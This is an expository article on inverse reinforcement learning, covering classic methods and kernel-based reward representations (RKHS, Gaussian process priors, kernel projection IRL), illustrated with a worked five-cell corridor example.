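# Kernel-based inverse reinforcement learning: recovering reward functions from demonstrations

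## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from an agent's behaviour the reward function it appears to be pursuing. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the opposite direction, starting from a reward, a number for each situation, and searching for the behaviour that collects the most of it. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) takes its definition of IRL from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who posed the problem in 1998. The task is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

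IRL is useful in practice because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Any driver can demonstrate this trade-off, though few could state the weights. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe IRL in their survey of the field as a way to model another agent's preferences without specifying its reward by hand. Sometimes the reward itself is of interest, and Ramachandran and Amir mention models of animal learning and poker programs that exploit an opponent's idiosyncrasies.

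IRL is a branch of imitation learning. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide the field into behavioural cloning, which copies a demonstrator's actions directly, and IRL, which learns the objectives behind them. IRL is less direct, but a learned reward can still apply when the setting changes. For example, if traffic changes, a planner can compute new driving behaviour from the same reward. This reuse is called transfer. It works only if the learned reward function has roughly the right shape, and most early methods allowed only linear functions. Kernels, functions that measure similarity between situations, allow far more flexible shapes.

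### The forward problem

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later rewards. A policy π is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly at random. The value of a policy is the discounted reward it collects on average:

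V(π) = E( R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … )

The quantity Q\*(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. Finding the best policy for a given reward is called the forward problem, and many IRL methods must solve it repeatedly.

Suppose an agent starts in cell 1 of a corridor of five cells. At each step it moves left, moves right or stays, and its moves always succeed. The reward is 1 in cell 3 and 0 everywhere else, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to walk to cell 3 and stay there. The agent reaches cell 3 at time 2, so its total discounted reward is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1.

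We can also compute the value from how often the policy visits each cell, with a visit at time t counting for γᵗ. For the corridor, these discounted visits, also known as the occupancy measure, are (1, 0.9, 8.1, 0, 0). They sum to 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, which is 10 here. Multiplying each cell's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results gives the value. So two policies with the same discounted visits have the same value, whatever the reward.

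Designers often describe a state by a short list of numbers, its features φ(s). Summing the features of the visited states, with discounting, and averaging over trajectories gives the policy's feature expectations:

μ(π) = E( φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … )

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), then V(π) = w·μ(π). Suppose the only feature in the corridor is the cell number. The feature expectation of the best policy is then 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 8.1 = 27.1.

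### The zero-reward problem

An IRL method receives an MDP without its reward, plus demonstrations by an expert. "Expert" means the observed agent, whether or not it behaves optimally. The method must return a reward that explains the demonstrations.

Take the most favourable case, in which the learner knows the expert's whole policy and knows that it is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, derives their condition in a few lines. A policy is optimal when its action in each state has at least as high a Q-value as any alternative. The immediate reward R(s) is the same for every action in s, so it cancels. What remains is a condition on where the actions lead:

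Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′), for every state s and action a,

where the sums run over successor states s′ and V(s′) is the policy's value from s′ onward.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every value is zero, so both sides of the condition are zero and it holds for any policy. The zero reward is therefore always a solution, but it is useless because it makes the expert's policy no better than any other.

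Requiring the expert's policy to be the only optimal one excludes the zero reward but, as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of the paper, still allows rewards arbitrarily close to it, since any reward that works can be multiplied by 0.001. Rewards that fit the expert's behaviour can also differ in more than scale. Suppose the reward in the corridor is 1 in cell 3 and 1.1 in cell 5. From cell 3, staying is worth 10, while going on to cell 5 is worth 1 + 0.81 × 11 = 9.91, because cell 5 is two steps away. The expert's walk to cell 3 is therefore still optimal. But an agent that starts in cell 5 should walk back to cell 3 under the true reward and stay put under the alternative. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) observe that the reward is not identifiable even from perfect information about optimal behaviour.

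So every IRL method needs a further rule for choosing among rewards. Ng and Russell looked for the reward that best separates the expert's policy from other policies. In a finite MDP, their method maximises the gap between the Q-value of the expert's action and that of the next best action, summed over states, minus a penalty λ‖R‖₁ on the total size of the rewards. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Ng and Russell present the rule as a heuristic. If λ is above a certain threshold, the solution is again zero reward everywhere. Later work settled on three other rules.

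### Matching feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng gave up on recovering the true reward and aimed to perform as well as the expert on it. Write μₑ for the expert's feature expectations. If a policy's feature expectations lie within ε of μₑ, then for any weight vector w of length at most 1,

|w·μ(π) − w·μₑ| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μₑ‖ ≤ ε.

The policy does about as well as the expert whatever the true weights are, so there is no need to know them. The following algorithm finds such a policy.

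1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin: maximise t subject to w·μₑ ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for each earlier policy πⱼ.
3. If t is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise solve the forward problem for the reward w·φ(s), add the resulting policy to the collection, and go back to step 2.

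Step 2 is the same optimisation that a support vector machine performs when it separates two sets of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler projection method, which tracks the closest point to μₑ found so far, μ̄, and sets w = μₑ − μ̄. Both methods produce a collection of policies, which the learner mixes by choosing one at random, with fixed weights, at the start of each trajectory and following it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are the average of the individual policies' feature expectations, using the same weights.

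With k features, both versions stop after on the order of k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)) iterations. Abbeel and Ng tested them on grids of 128 by 128 cells, with one feature for each of 64 square blocks, and found that they converged at similar rates, with the projection version slightly faster. Because the true reward was built from those same 64 features, the experiment is a fair test of the algorithm but doesn't test the assumption that the reward is linear.

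### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argue in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching replaces one ambiguity with another, because many policies can produce the same feature expectations. When the expert is suboptimal, the learner may need a mixture of policies. Many different mixtures can match the expert's feature expectations, and Abbeel and Ng give no reason to prefer one of them.

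Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over paths that matches the expert's features and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, in the sense of having maximum entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, that distribution is

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) is the sum of the features along it, θ holds the reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more likely than worse ones. An expert who makes mistakes does not break the model. Mistakes merely have low probability.

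To fit θ, the learner maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient is the expert's average feature counts minus the expected counts under the current θ. Computing the expected counts takes two sweeps through the MDP. A backward sweep sums the exponentiated rewards of all paths leading on from each state, which gives a probability for each action. A forward sweep then applies those probabilities to the starting distribution to get expected visits. When the gradient is zero, the expected feature counts match the expert's, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies.

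When outcomes are uncertain, the formula is only an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour. A successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, has largely replaced it. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) call the newer method the most popular formulation of IRL.

### Bayesian inference

Ramachandran and Amir do not choose a single reward at all. They keep a probability distribution over rewards and update it on what the expert does. Their model of the expert makes an action more likely the higher its Q-value, with a parameter α for confidence in the expert's skill. After observing state-action pairs (s₁, a₁), …, (sₙ, aₙ), the learner's distribution is

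P(R | demonstrations) ∝ exp( α Σ Q\*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R) ) × P(R).

The prior P(R) now determines which rewards to favour among those that explain the behaviour equally well. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states should have negligible reward, and a Beta prior if a few goal states should stand out. They also prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior if the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, so the algorithm's heuristic for choosing among rewards is equivalent to a prior in that case.

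Acting on a distribution over rewards is easy because the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so the best policy for the average reward also minimises the expected loss. Computing that average is hard. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves between neighbouring rewards on a grid, keeps the current optimal policy, and solves the forward problem again only when a step makes that policy suboptimal. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a sampler whose steps are much simpler to compute and which scales better than PolicyWalk on discrete problems.

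On random MDPs of 10 to 1,000 states, Ramachandran and Amir's method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm and lost less value. One simulated expert had not finished learning, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. These deliberate imperfections suit Ramachandran and Amir's method, which allows for mistakes by the expert.

Ziebart and colleagues object that this action-by-action model of the expert makes a route's probability depend on where the routes fork, even when they are equally good. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B. One is separate from the start, while the other two share their first road and fork later. The action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of one half and the others one quarter each, whereas the maximum entropy model gives each route one third.

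Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using a road network of over 300,000 segments. On 7,403 test trips, the maximum entropy model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 75.3% for a maximum-margin method. Predicting the fastest route scored 72.4%. The maximum entropy model's improvement is statistically significant but not large.

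### The corridor with a linear reward

Abbeel and Ng, like Ziebart and colleagues, assume a reward that is linear in features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists both among several early works that combine hand-selected features in this way. Ramachandran and Amir instead store a separate reward value for each state. Such a table can represent any reward, but realistic problems have too many states for it, and a table for one city's roads has no entries for another's. A linear reward applies wherever the same features do, but the designer has to pick the right features.

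In the corridor, the designer has picked the wrong feature. With position as the only feature, the reward must be w times the cell number. If w is positive, the best policy walks to cell 5, and if w is negative, it stays in cell 1. If w is zero, every policy is equally good, which is the zero-reward problem again. No value of w makes cell 3 better than every other cell. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't help, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total.

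Feature matching nonetheless succeeds completely by its own measure. Suppose the projection method starts from the policy "stay in cell 1", whose feature expectation is 10. The expert's is 27.1, so w is positive, and the forward problem returns "walk to cell 5 and stay", with a feature expectation of 40.951. Randomly choosing the first policy with probability 0.4475 and the second with probability 0.5525 matches the expert's feature expectation exactly, so the algorithm stops with an error of zero.

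| Policy | Discounted visits to cells 1 to 5 | Feature expectation | True reward earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: walk to 3 and stay | 1, 0.9, 8.1, 0, 0 | 27.1 | 8.1 |
| Stay in 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Walk to 5 and stay | 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561 | 40.951 | 0.81 |
| Mixture of the last two | 5.03, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 3.62 | 27.1 | 0.45 |

The mixture earns about 0.45, while the expert earns 8.1. It gets the average position right by spending most of its time at the two ends, and its only reward comes from passing through cell 3 on the way to cell 5.

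Abbeel and Ng show that when the reward is not quite linear, the learner's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the largest error of the best linear fit. Here that fit is w = 1/8, which is off by 0.625 in cells 3 and 5. The discounted visits of two policies can differ by at most 20 in total, so the bound allows a shortfall of up to 12.5. The expert earns only 8.1, so the bound is uninformative.

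The probabilistic methods have the same limitation if they use the same feature. Over five time steps, the positions in the walks 1-2-3-3-3 and 1-2-2-3-4 both sum to 12, so the maximum entropy model gives the walks equal probability for every θ, although the first collects three times the true reward of the second. In the Bayesian model with a linear reward, no w makes "stay" the single most probable action in cell 3, however long the expert stays there.

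Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, measure failures of this kind by the expected value difference. Find the best deterministic policy for the learned reward, compute its value under the true reward, and subtract this from the value of the best policy for the true reward:

EVD = V(best policy for true R; true R) − V(best policy for learned R; true R)

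For the corridor, a linear reward with positive w scores 8.1 − 0.81 = 7.29, and one with negative w scores the full 8.1. Experimenters can use this measure only when they know the true reward.

A bad reward can also look good because its expected value difference is low in one environment. The reward that gives 1 in cell 3 and 1.1 in cell 5 has a difference of zero when the agent starts in cell 1, but 8.1 when it starts in cell 5. Levine and colleagues therefore score each learned reward both in the environment that produced it and in four new random ones.

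One way to fix the corridor example is to give each cell its own feature. The feature expectations are then the expected discounted visits to each cell, so a policy that matches all five has the same expected return as the expert, whatever the reward in each cell. But this is the same tabular representation that Ramachandran and Amir use. It needs one weight per state, and learning about the reward in cell 3 doesn't help the learner infer the reward in cell 4.

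## Rewards built from kernels

Kernel methods link the entries of a reward table, so what the learner infers about one state's reward also informs its estimates for similar states. The designer chooses the kernel, a function that measures how similar two states are.

### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel k(x, y) takes two inputs and returns a number that measures their similarity. It must be symmetric, and it must satisfy

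Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0

for every finite set of inputs x₁, …, xₙ and all real numbers c₁, …, cₙ. A function with this property is positive semi-definite, though many authors shorten the term to "positive definite". If K is the kernel matrix, the n-by-n table of the values k(xᵢ, xⱼ), the condition is cᵀKc ≥ 0.

A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which similarity fades. With ℓ = 1, a corridor cell has similarity 1 with itself, 0.61 with its neighbour, 0.14 with a cell two steps away and 0.01 with a cell three steps away. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, write the same kernel without the 2, so a length scale copied from one paper to another may need converting.

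Positive semi-definiteness guarantees that the kernel is an inner product of features, meaning that k(x, y) = ψ(x)·ψ(y) for some feature map ψ. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) gives the example of two-coordinate inputs x with features (x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂). The inner product of these features for x and y is (x·y)², so it can be computed by squaring the ordinary inner product. An algorithm that uses its data only through inner products can therefore work in the larger feature space without constructing it, which is known as the kernel trick. The Gaussian kernel's feature map has infinitely many components, but evaluating the kernel requires computing only one exponential.

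Now fix one argument of the kernel and let the other vary. The result is a function, k(x, ·), which for the Gaussian kernel is a bump that peaks at x. The reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of k consists of all weighted sums of such functions, plus the limits of those sums. For f = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, ·) and g = Σ bⱼk(yⱼ, ·), the inner product is

⟨f, g⟩ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

Setting g = k(x, ·) gives ⟨f, k(x, ·)⟩ = Σ aᵢk(xᵢ, x) = f(x). Evaluating f at x is therefore the same as taking its inner product with k(x, ·), which is called the reproducing property.

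The RKHS norm is ‖f‖ = √⟨f, f⟩, which equals √(aᵀKa) for a finite sum. It grows with a function's size and roughness. For the Matérn kernels, a family with adjustable smoothness, Kanagawa and colleagues show that in standard cases the squared norm matches, up to constant factors, the total squared size of the function and its derivatives up to a certain order. Vakili and Olkhovskaya (2024), in *Kernel-Based Function Approximation for Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, describe the RKHS as a linear model with infinitely many features, so a kernel reward is still linear in those features. The squared norm is then the sum of the squared weights.

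### The reward as a weighted sum

A kernel reward has the form

R(s) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(sᵢ, s),

with one weight αᵢ for each centre sᵢ. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025), in *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, adopt this form for large populations of interacting agents. They assume that the true reward belongs to the RKHS, so that a sum of this kind either equals it or comes as close as desired.

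A linear reward has one weight per feature, and a lookup table has one per state. A kernel reward has one weight per centre, and each weight affects the reward of every state similar to that centre. Adding centres allows the reward function to have a more complicated shape.

In the corridor, the single bump k(3, ·) gives rewards of 0.14, 0.61, 1, 0.61 and 0.14 in cells 1 to 5. The reward is highest in cell 3, so the best policy is to walk there and stay. The kernel's only input is the cell number, yet no reward linear in the cell number could produce this behaviour.

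The true reward, 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere, can also be built from kernels. The weights 1.23, −2.92, 4.20, −2.92 and 1.23 on the five cells produce it, with the negative weights cancelling the sides of the central bump. Its norm is 2.05, compared with 1 for k(3, ·). Both functions equal 1 in cell 3, but the true reward has the larger norm because it drops to zero within one cell.

The designer still has to choose the kernel's inputs. The kernel usually compares states through their features, as k(φ(s), φ(s′)), so two states with identical features receive identical rewards whatever the weights. A kernel on cell number can represent a reward that peaks in the middle of the corridor, but not one that depends on whether a door is open.

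### Value as an inner product

Write d(s) for a policy's discounted visits to state s, so that its value is the sum of d(s)R(s). By the reproducing property, R(s) is the inner product of R with k(s, ·), and since inner products are linear, the sum can move inside:

V(π) = Σ d(s) R(s) = Σ d(s) ⟨R, k(s, ·)⟩ = ⟨R, Σ d(s) k(s, ·)⟩ = ⟨R, m(π)⟩.

The function m(π) = Σ d(s) k(s, ·) is the kernel embedding of the policy's discounted visits. It places a bump on every state, scaled by how often the policy visits that state. The embedding depends on the policy and the environment but not on the reward, so a learner can compute it once and use it to evaluate the policy under any reward in the space.

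This has the same form as the linear identity V(π) = w·μ(π), with the reward function in place of the weights w and the embedding in place of the feature expectations μ(π). *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) treats the two cases together. Its feature map takes values in a general Hilbert space, which is a space of k-dimensional vectors for linear rewards and an RKHS for kernel rewards. The paper uses long-run visit frequencies instead of discounted visits, and feature expectations are still a sum of features weighted by visits.

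With finitely many states, the identity becomes a matrix product. Rucker, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Human Apprenticeship Learning via Kernel-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the value as αᵀKd, where α holds the reward's weights, K is the kernel matrix, and d holds the discounted visits to each state. The learner can estimate the expert's d by adding γᵗ to the entry for the state the expert occupies at each time t, then averaging over the demonstrations.

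Now compare two policies. Their values differ by ⟨R, m(π) − m(π′)⟩, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an inner product to the product of the norms:

|V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ ‖R‖ × ‖m(π) − m(π′)‖.

The second factor is the kernel distance between the policies, √(δᵀKδ), where δ is the difference between their discounted visits. Dividing the visits by their total, 1/(1 − γ), turns them into probability distributions, and the distance between those is a standard statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy.

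Rucker and colleagues derive this bound for rewards of norm at most 1. A policy whose embedding lies within ε of the expert's then earns a return within ε of the expert's under any of those rewards. Abbeel and Ng gave the same guarantee for linear rewards. The kernel version covers many more reward functions. No smaller bound would hold for all of them, because a reward proportional to m(π) − m(π′) attains this one.

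The mixture of "stay in cell 1" and "walk to cell 5" shows what has changed. Subtracting its discounted visits from the expert's gives

δ = (−4.03, 0.40, 7.65, −0.40, −3.62).

These differences sum to zero when weighted by cell number, which is why the linear method stopped. With the Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, however, δᵀKδ is 72.2, so the mixture is at a kernel distance of about 8.5 from the expert. For comparison, no policy's embedding in this corridor has a norm above 10.

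Under the reward k(3, ·), the expert earns 8.78 and the mixture earns 2.16. The gap of about 6.6 is below the bound of 1 × 8.5 = 8.5. Under the true reward, the gap is 7.65, which is also below the bound of 2.05 × 8.5 = 17.4.

In practice nobody knows the norm of the expert's reward, so the bound guarantees a particular loss only under an assumption about how complicated that reward is. The reward may also lie outside the RKHS. Kanagawa and colleagues note that the Gaussian kernel's RKHS on continuous inputs contains only infinitely differentiable functions. This excludes a reward that jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a goal region. Kernel sums can approximate such a reward, but their norms grow without limit as the approximation improves, which weakens the bound. With finitely many distinct inputs, as in the corridor, the Gaussian kernel's RKHS contains every function.

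### The representer theorem

On continuous inputs, the Gaussian kernel's RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, and a learner cannot search all of them. The representer theorem often makes this unnecessary. Suppose the learner minimises

L(R(x₁), …, R(xₙ)) + Ω(‖R‖),

where the loss L depends on the reward only through its values at n points and the penalty Ω never decreases as the norm grows. If a minimiser exists, then there is one of the form R = Σ αᵢk(xᵢ, ·). The learner needs to find only n weights.

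The proof splits any candidate R into a linear combination of the functions k(xᵢ, ·) and a remainder orthogonal to all of them. By the reproducing property, the remainder's value at xᵢ is its inner product with k(xᵢ, ·), which is zero. Removing the remainder therefore leaves the loss unchanged and cannot increase the norm.

*When is there a Representer Theorem?* (Schlegel, 2018) calls the representer theorem the core of kernel methods because it makes the problem computationally tractable. The familiar case uses the squared norm as the penalty. A 2008 paper with the same main title showed that the known sufficient condition on the penalty is also necessary, and *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces* (2012) extended the result to lower-semicontinuous penalties, some of which have jumps.

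In ordinary regression, the n points are the inputs with measured function values. IRL has no measurements of the reward. The probability that the expert stays in cell 3 depends on the rewards in all the cells it could have walked to instead. The likelihoods used in Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL therefore involve the reward at every state the agent could reach, including states the expert never visited.

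In a finite MDP the theorem still applies to these likelihoods, but it allows one weight per state, as many as a lookup table has. The kernel's advantage is statistical, since the penalty ties the weights of similar states together. In a continuous environment the likelihood can depend on the reward at infinitely many states, in which case the theorem gives no finite form. Some methods then approximate the reward using its values at a small set of inputs, called inducing points, which determine it everywhere else. The theorem does not justify this additional approximation.

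Objectives that compare the expert with a finite list of policies are easier to handle. *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines* (2012) proves a version of the representer theorem for losses that depend on a function's average under each of n probability distributions. The best function is then a weighted sum of the distributions' embeddings. Since a policy's value is an average reward multiplied by a constant, the reward function needs only one weight per policy, however many states there are.

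Abbeel and Ng's margin step meets this condition when the reward comes from an RKHS. The step uses only the values of the expert and the earlier policies, and its limit on the length of the weight vector acts as a penalty that is zero up to length 1 and infinite beyond that. The theorem does not cover Ng and Russell's linear programme, because it penalises the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, which is not a function of the RKHS norm.

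Rucker and colleagues apply the theorem to Abbeel and Ng's limit on the number of iterations. This limit grows with the number of features, which is infinite for a Gaussian kernel. But if the states have only N distinct feature vectors, the search stays within a space of at most N dimensions, and the limit remains finite.

### Gaussian process priors

The penalty on the RKHS norm also has a Bayesian interpretation. A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian, with covariances set by a kernel. Take a GP with mean zero as the prior over rewards, and let r be the list of rewards at n states. If K is invertible, the log of the prior density is

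log P(r) = −½ rᵀK⁻¹r + constant.

For a kernel reward with centres at those states, r = Kα, so rᵀK⁻¹r = αᵀKα = ‖R‖². The negative log prior is therefore half the squared RKHS norm, plus a constant. Minimising

−log P(demonstrations | R) + ½‖R‖²

is the same as maximising the posterior probability of the rewards. A learner who penalises the RKHS norm in this way finds the most probable reward under a GP prior with the same kernel, whether or not they think of it as Bayesian.

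The zero reward has the smallest norm and is the most probable reward before the learner sees any demonstrations. If the learner required only that the expert's policy be optimal, the penalty would always select the zero reward. A likelihood prevents this because a zero reward makes every action equally probable, so an expert would be unlikely to always walk to cell 3.

In regression with Gaussian noise, the most probable function under a GP is also the average one. Kanagawa and colleagues cite a 1970 result that kernel ridge regression, which minimises mean squared error plus a penalty on the squared RKHS norm, gives the GP's posterior mean when the penalty's strength is the noise variance divided by the number of observations. In IRL, the likelihood depends on the solution of the forward problem and is not Gaussian in the reward, so the most probable and average rewards generally differ.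 The penalised method returns the most probable reward, but Ramachandran and Amir minimise the expected loss, which requires the average.

Under the GP prior, the kernel distance is also the standard deviation of the value gap between two policies. The gap is Σ δ(s)R(s), a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian rewards. Its mean is zero and its variance is δᵀKδ, the square of the kernel distance. For the expert and the mixture in the corridor, 8.5 is therefore both the largest possible gap for a reward of norm 1 and the standard deviation of the gap for a reward drawn from the prior. Kanagawa and colleagues prove the general equivalence for probability distributions.

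The two approaches make different assumptions about the true reward. When the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a function drawn from the GP lies outside it with probability one. Such draws are slightly rougher than the functions in the RKHS, but Kanagawa and colleagues explain that the draws belong to a slightly larger RKHS under suitable conditions. The distinction disappears when there are finitely many states.

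### What the length scale does

The choice of kernel determines which policies look different and which rewards look simple. In the table below, the kernel distance is between the expert and the mixture, and the bound is that distance times the norm of the true reward. The actual gap under the true reward is 7.65 in every row.

| Kernel on cell number | Similarity of cells 3 and 4 | Kernel distance | Norm of true reward | Bound on the gap |
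|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, ℓ = 0.3 | 0.004 | 9.4 | 1.0 | 9.4 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 1 | 0.61 | 8.5 | 2.05 | 17.4 |
| Gaussian, ℓ = 3 | 0.95 | 2.5 | 100 | 247 |
| Linear, k(x, y) = xy | 12 | 0 | outside the RKHS | none |

With a linear kernel, the kernel method reduces to the linear method. If k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), then Σ αᵢφ(sᵢ)·φ(s) equals w·φ(s), where w = Σ αᵢφ(sᵢ). The kernel distance is then the distance between feature expectations, which is zero here.

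At ℓ = 0.3, the kernel treats cells 3 and 4 as almost unrelated. The kernel matrix is nearly the identity, so each weight controls one cell and the reward is in effect a lookup table. The bound is the tightest of the four because the true reward is an isolated spike, which a narrow kernel can represent with a small norm. But the bound assumes that both policies' visits are known exactly, and it doesn't measure how well the learner generalises from a few demonstrations. Suppose the only information available were that the reward in cell 3 is 1. The smallest-norm reward consistent with that is k(3, ·), which assigns cell 4 a reward of 0.004 at ℓ = 0.3, 0.61 at ℓ = 1 and 0.95 at ℓ = 3. The narrow kernel's prediction is nearly right here because the true value is 0. If the reward changed gradually along the corridor, the same kernel would still predict almost no reward in the neighbouring cell,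 and the learner would need evidence about every cell.

A long length scale causes the opposite problem. At ℓ = 3, neighbouring cells are nearly interchangeable under the kernel, so a reward that singles out cell 3 has to combine large positive and negative weights that almost cancel. That reward has a norm of 100, so a penalty on the norm would push the learner towards a much flatter one. As ℓ grows further, the kernel matrix approaches all ones and only constant rewards have a small norm, and under these every policy is equally good. The kernel distance between any two policies shrinks to zero because their discounted visits have the same total.

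The designer chooses a kernel's smoothness separately from its length scale. The Laplace kernel, exp(−|x − y|/h) on a line, has a sharp corner at its peak, and its RKHS contains functions with kinks. It is the roughest of the commonly used Matérn kernels, and the Gaussian is the limit of the family as smoothness increases. A Matérn kernel is therefore a more natural choice than the Gaussian if the designer expects the reward to change abruptly, such as at the edge of a road.

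The inputs do not have to be numbers either. Kanagawa and colleagues list kernels for strings, trees, graphs and molecules, so states could take any of these forms. The designer can set the length scale by hand, as here, or estimate it from the demonstrations, as GP methods usually do.

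## Kernel projection: matching the expert's visits

Abbeel and Ng's projection method uses feature expectations only through inner products, so a kernel can replace hand-picked features. Rucker and colleagues call the resulting algorithm kernel projection inverse reinforcement learning (KPIRL). They used it in an experiment to learn a reward from one person's play in a web game, then used that reward to coach other players. Like the linear method, KPIRL builds up a mixture of policies.

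### The algorithm

The kernel compares states through their features, so KPIRL only has to track how often a policy produces each distinct feature vector. Suppose there are N of these vectors. A policy's discounted visits then form a list d of N numbers, and the kernel matrix K is N by N. In the corridor the only feature is the cell number, so N = 5. The steps are:

1. Estimate the expert's discounted visits, dₑ, by averaging over the demonstrations.
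2. Pick a random reward, solve the forward problem for it, and let d̄ be the visits of the resulting policy.
3. Compute the kernel distance between dₑ and d̄. Stop if it is at most ε.
4. Form the reward R = K(dₑ − d̄).
5. Solve the forward problem for R and compute the visits d of the best policy.
6. Compute the step size κ = (d − d̄)ᵀK(dₑ − d̄) / (d − d̄)ᵀK(d − d̄).
7. Replace d̄ with d̄ + κ(d − d̄) and return to step 3.

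With a linear kernel, this is Abbeel and Ng's projection method.

In step 4, the kernel reward R weights each state by the expert's visits minus the mixture's, so it has a positive bump at each state the expert visits more often and a negative bump at each state the mixture visits more often. R attains the bound on the value gap between the expert and the mixture, so no other reward of the same norm gives a larger gap in the expert's favor. Statisticians call R the witness function.

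Step 6 finds the point closest to dₑ on the line from the old mixture to the new policy. Write δ = dₑ − d̄, a = d − d̄ and ⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀKy. After a step of size κ, the squared distance to the expert is

⟨δ − κa, δ − κa⟩ = ⟨δ, δ⟩ − 2κ⟨a, δ⟩ + κ²⟨a, a⟩,

which is smallest at κ = ⟨a, δ⟩ / ⟨a, a⟩.

For d̄ to remain the visits of a genuine mixture, κ has to lie between 0 and 1. It does if the learner solves the forward problem exactly and some policy really produces dₑ. The new policy is then the best one for R, so its lead over the mixture is at least as large as the expert's, which means ⟨a, δ⟩ ≥ ⟨δ, δ⟩ > 0. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

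⟨a, δ⟩² ≤ ⟨a, a⟩⟨δ, δ⟩ ≤ ⟨a, a⟩⟨a, δ⟩,

and dividing by ⟨a, δ⟩ gives ⟨a, δ⟩ ≤ ⟨a, a⟩, so κ is at most 1. The updated mixture follows the new policy with probability κ and the old mixture otherwise. If the learner solves the forward problem only roughly, κ can fall outside this range, and d̄ may then describe no mixture at all.

### One step in the corridor

KPIRL can start from the mixture of "stay in cell 1" and "walk to cell 5", where the linear method stopped, and use the Gaussian kernel with length scale 1.

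| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's visits | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture's visits | 5.03 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 3.62 |
| Difference | −4.03 | 0.40 | 7.65 | −0.40 | −3.62 |
| New reward | −2.8 | 2.5 | 6.6 | 2.0 | −2.8 |

The kernel distance is 8.5, so the algorithm continues. Each entry of the new reward is a sum over all five differences, weighted by similarity. Cell 4, for example, gets −0.40 from its own difference, 0.61 × 7.65 = 4.64 from cell 3, 0.61 × (−3.62) = −2.20 from cell 5, and almost nothing from the other two. The expert never visits cell 4, but the cell's total reward is about 2.0 because it is next to cell 3, where the expert spends most of its time.

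The best policy for this reward moves to cell 3 and stays there. Its visits equal the expert's, so κ = 1, the new distance is zero, and the algorithm stops after one step.

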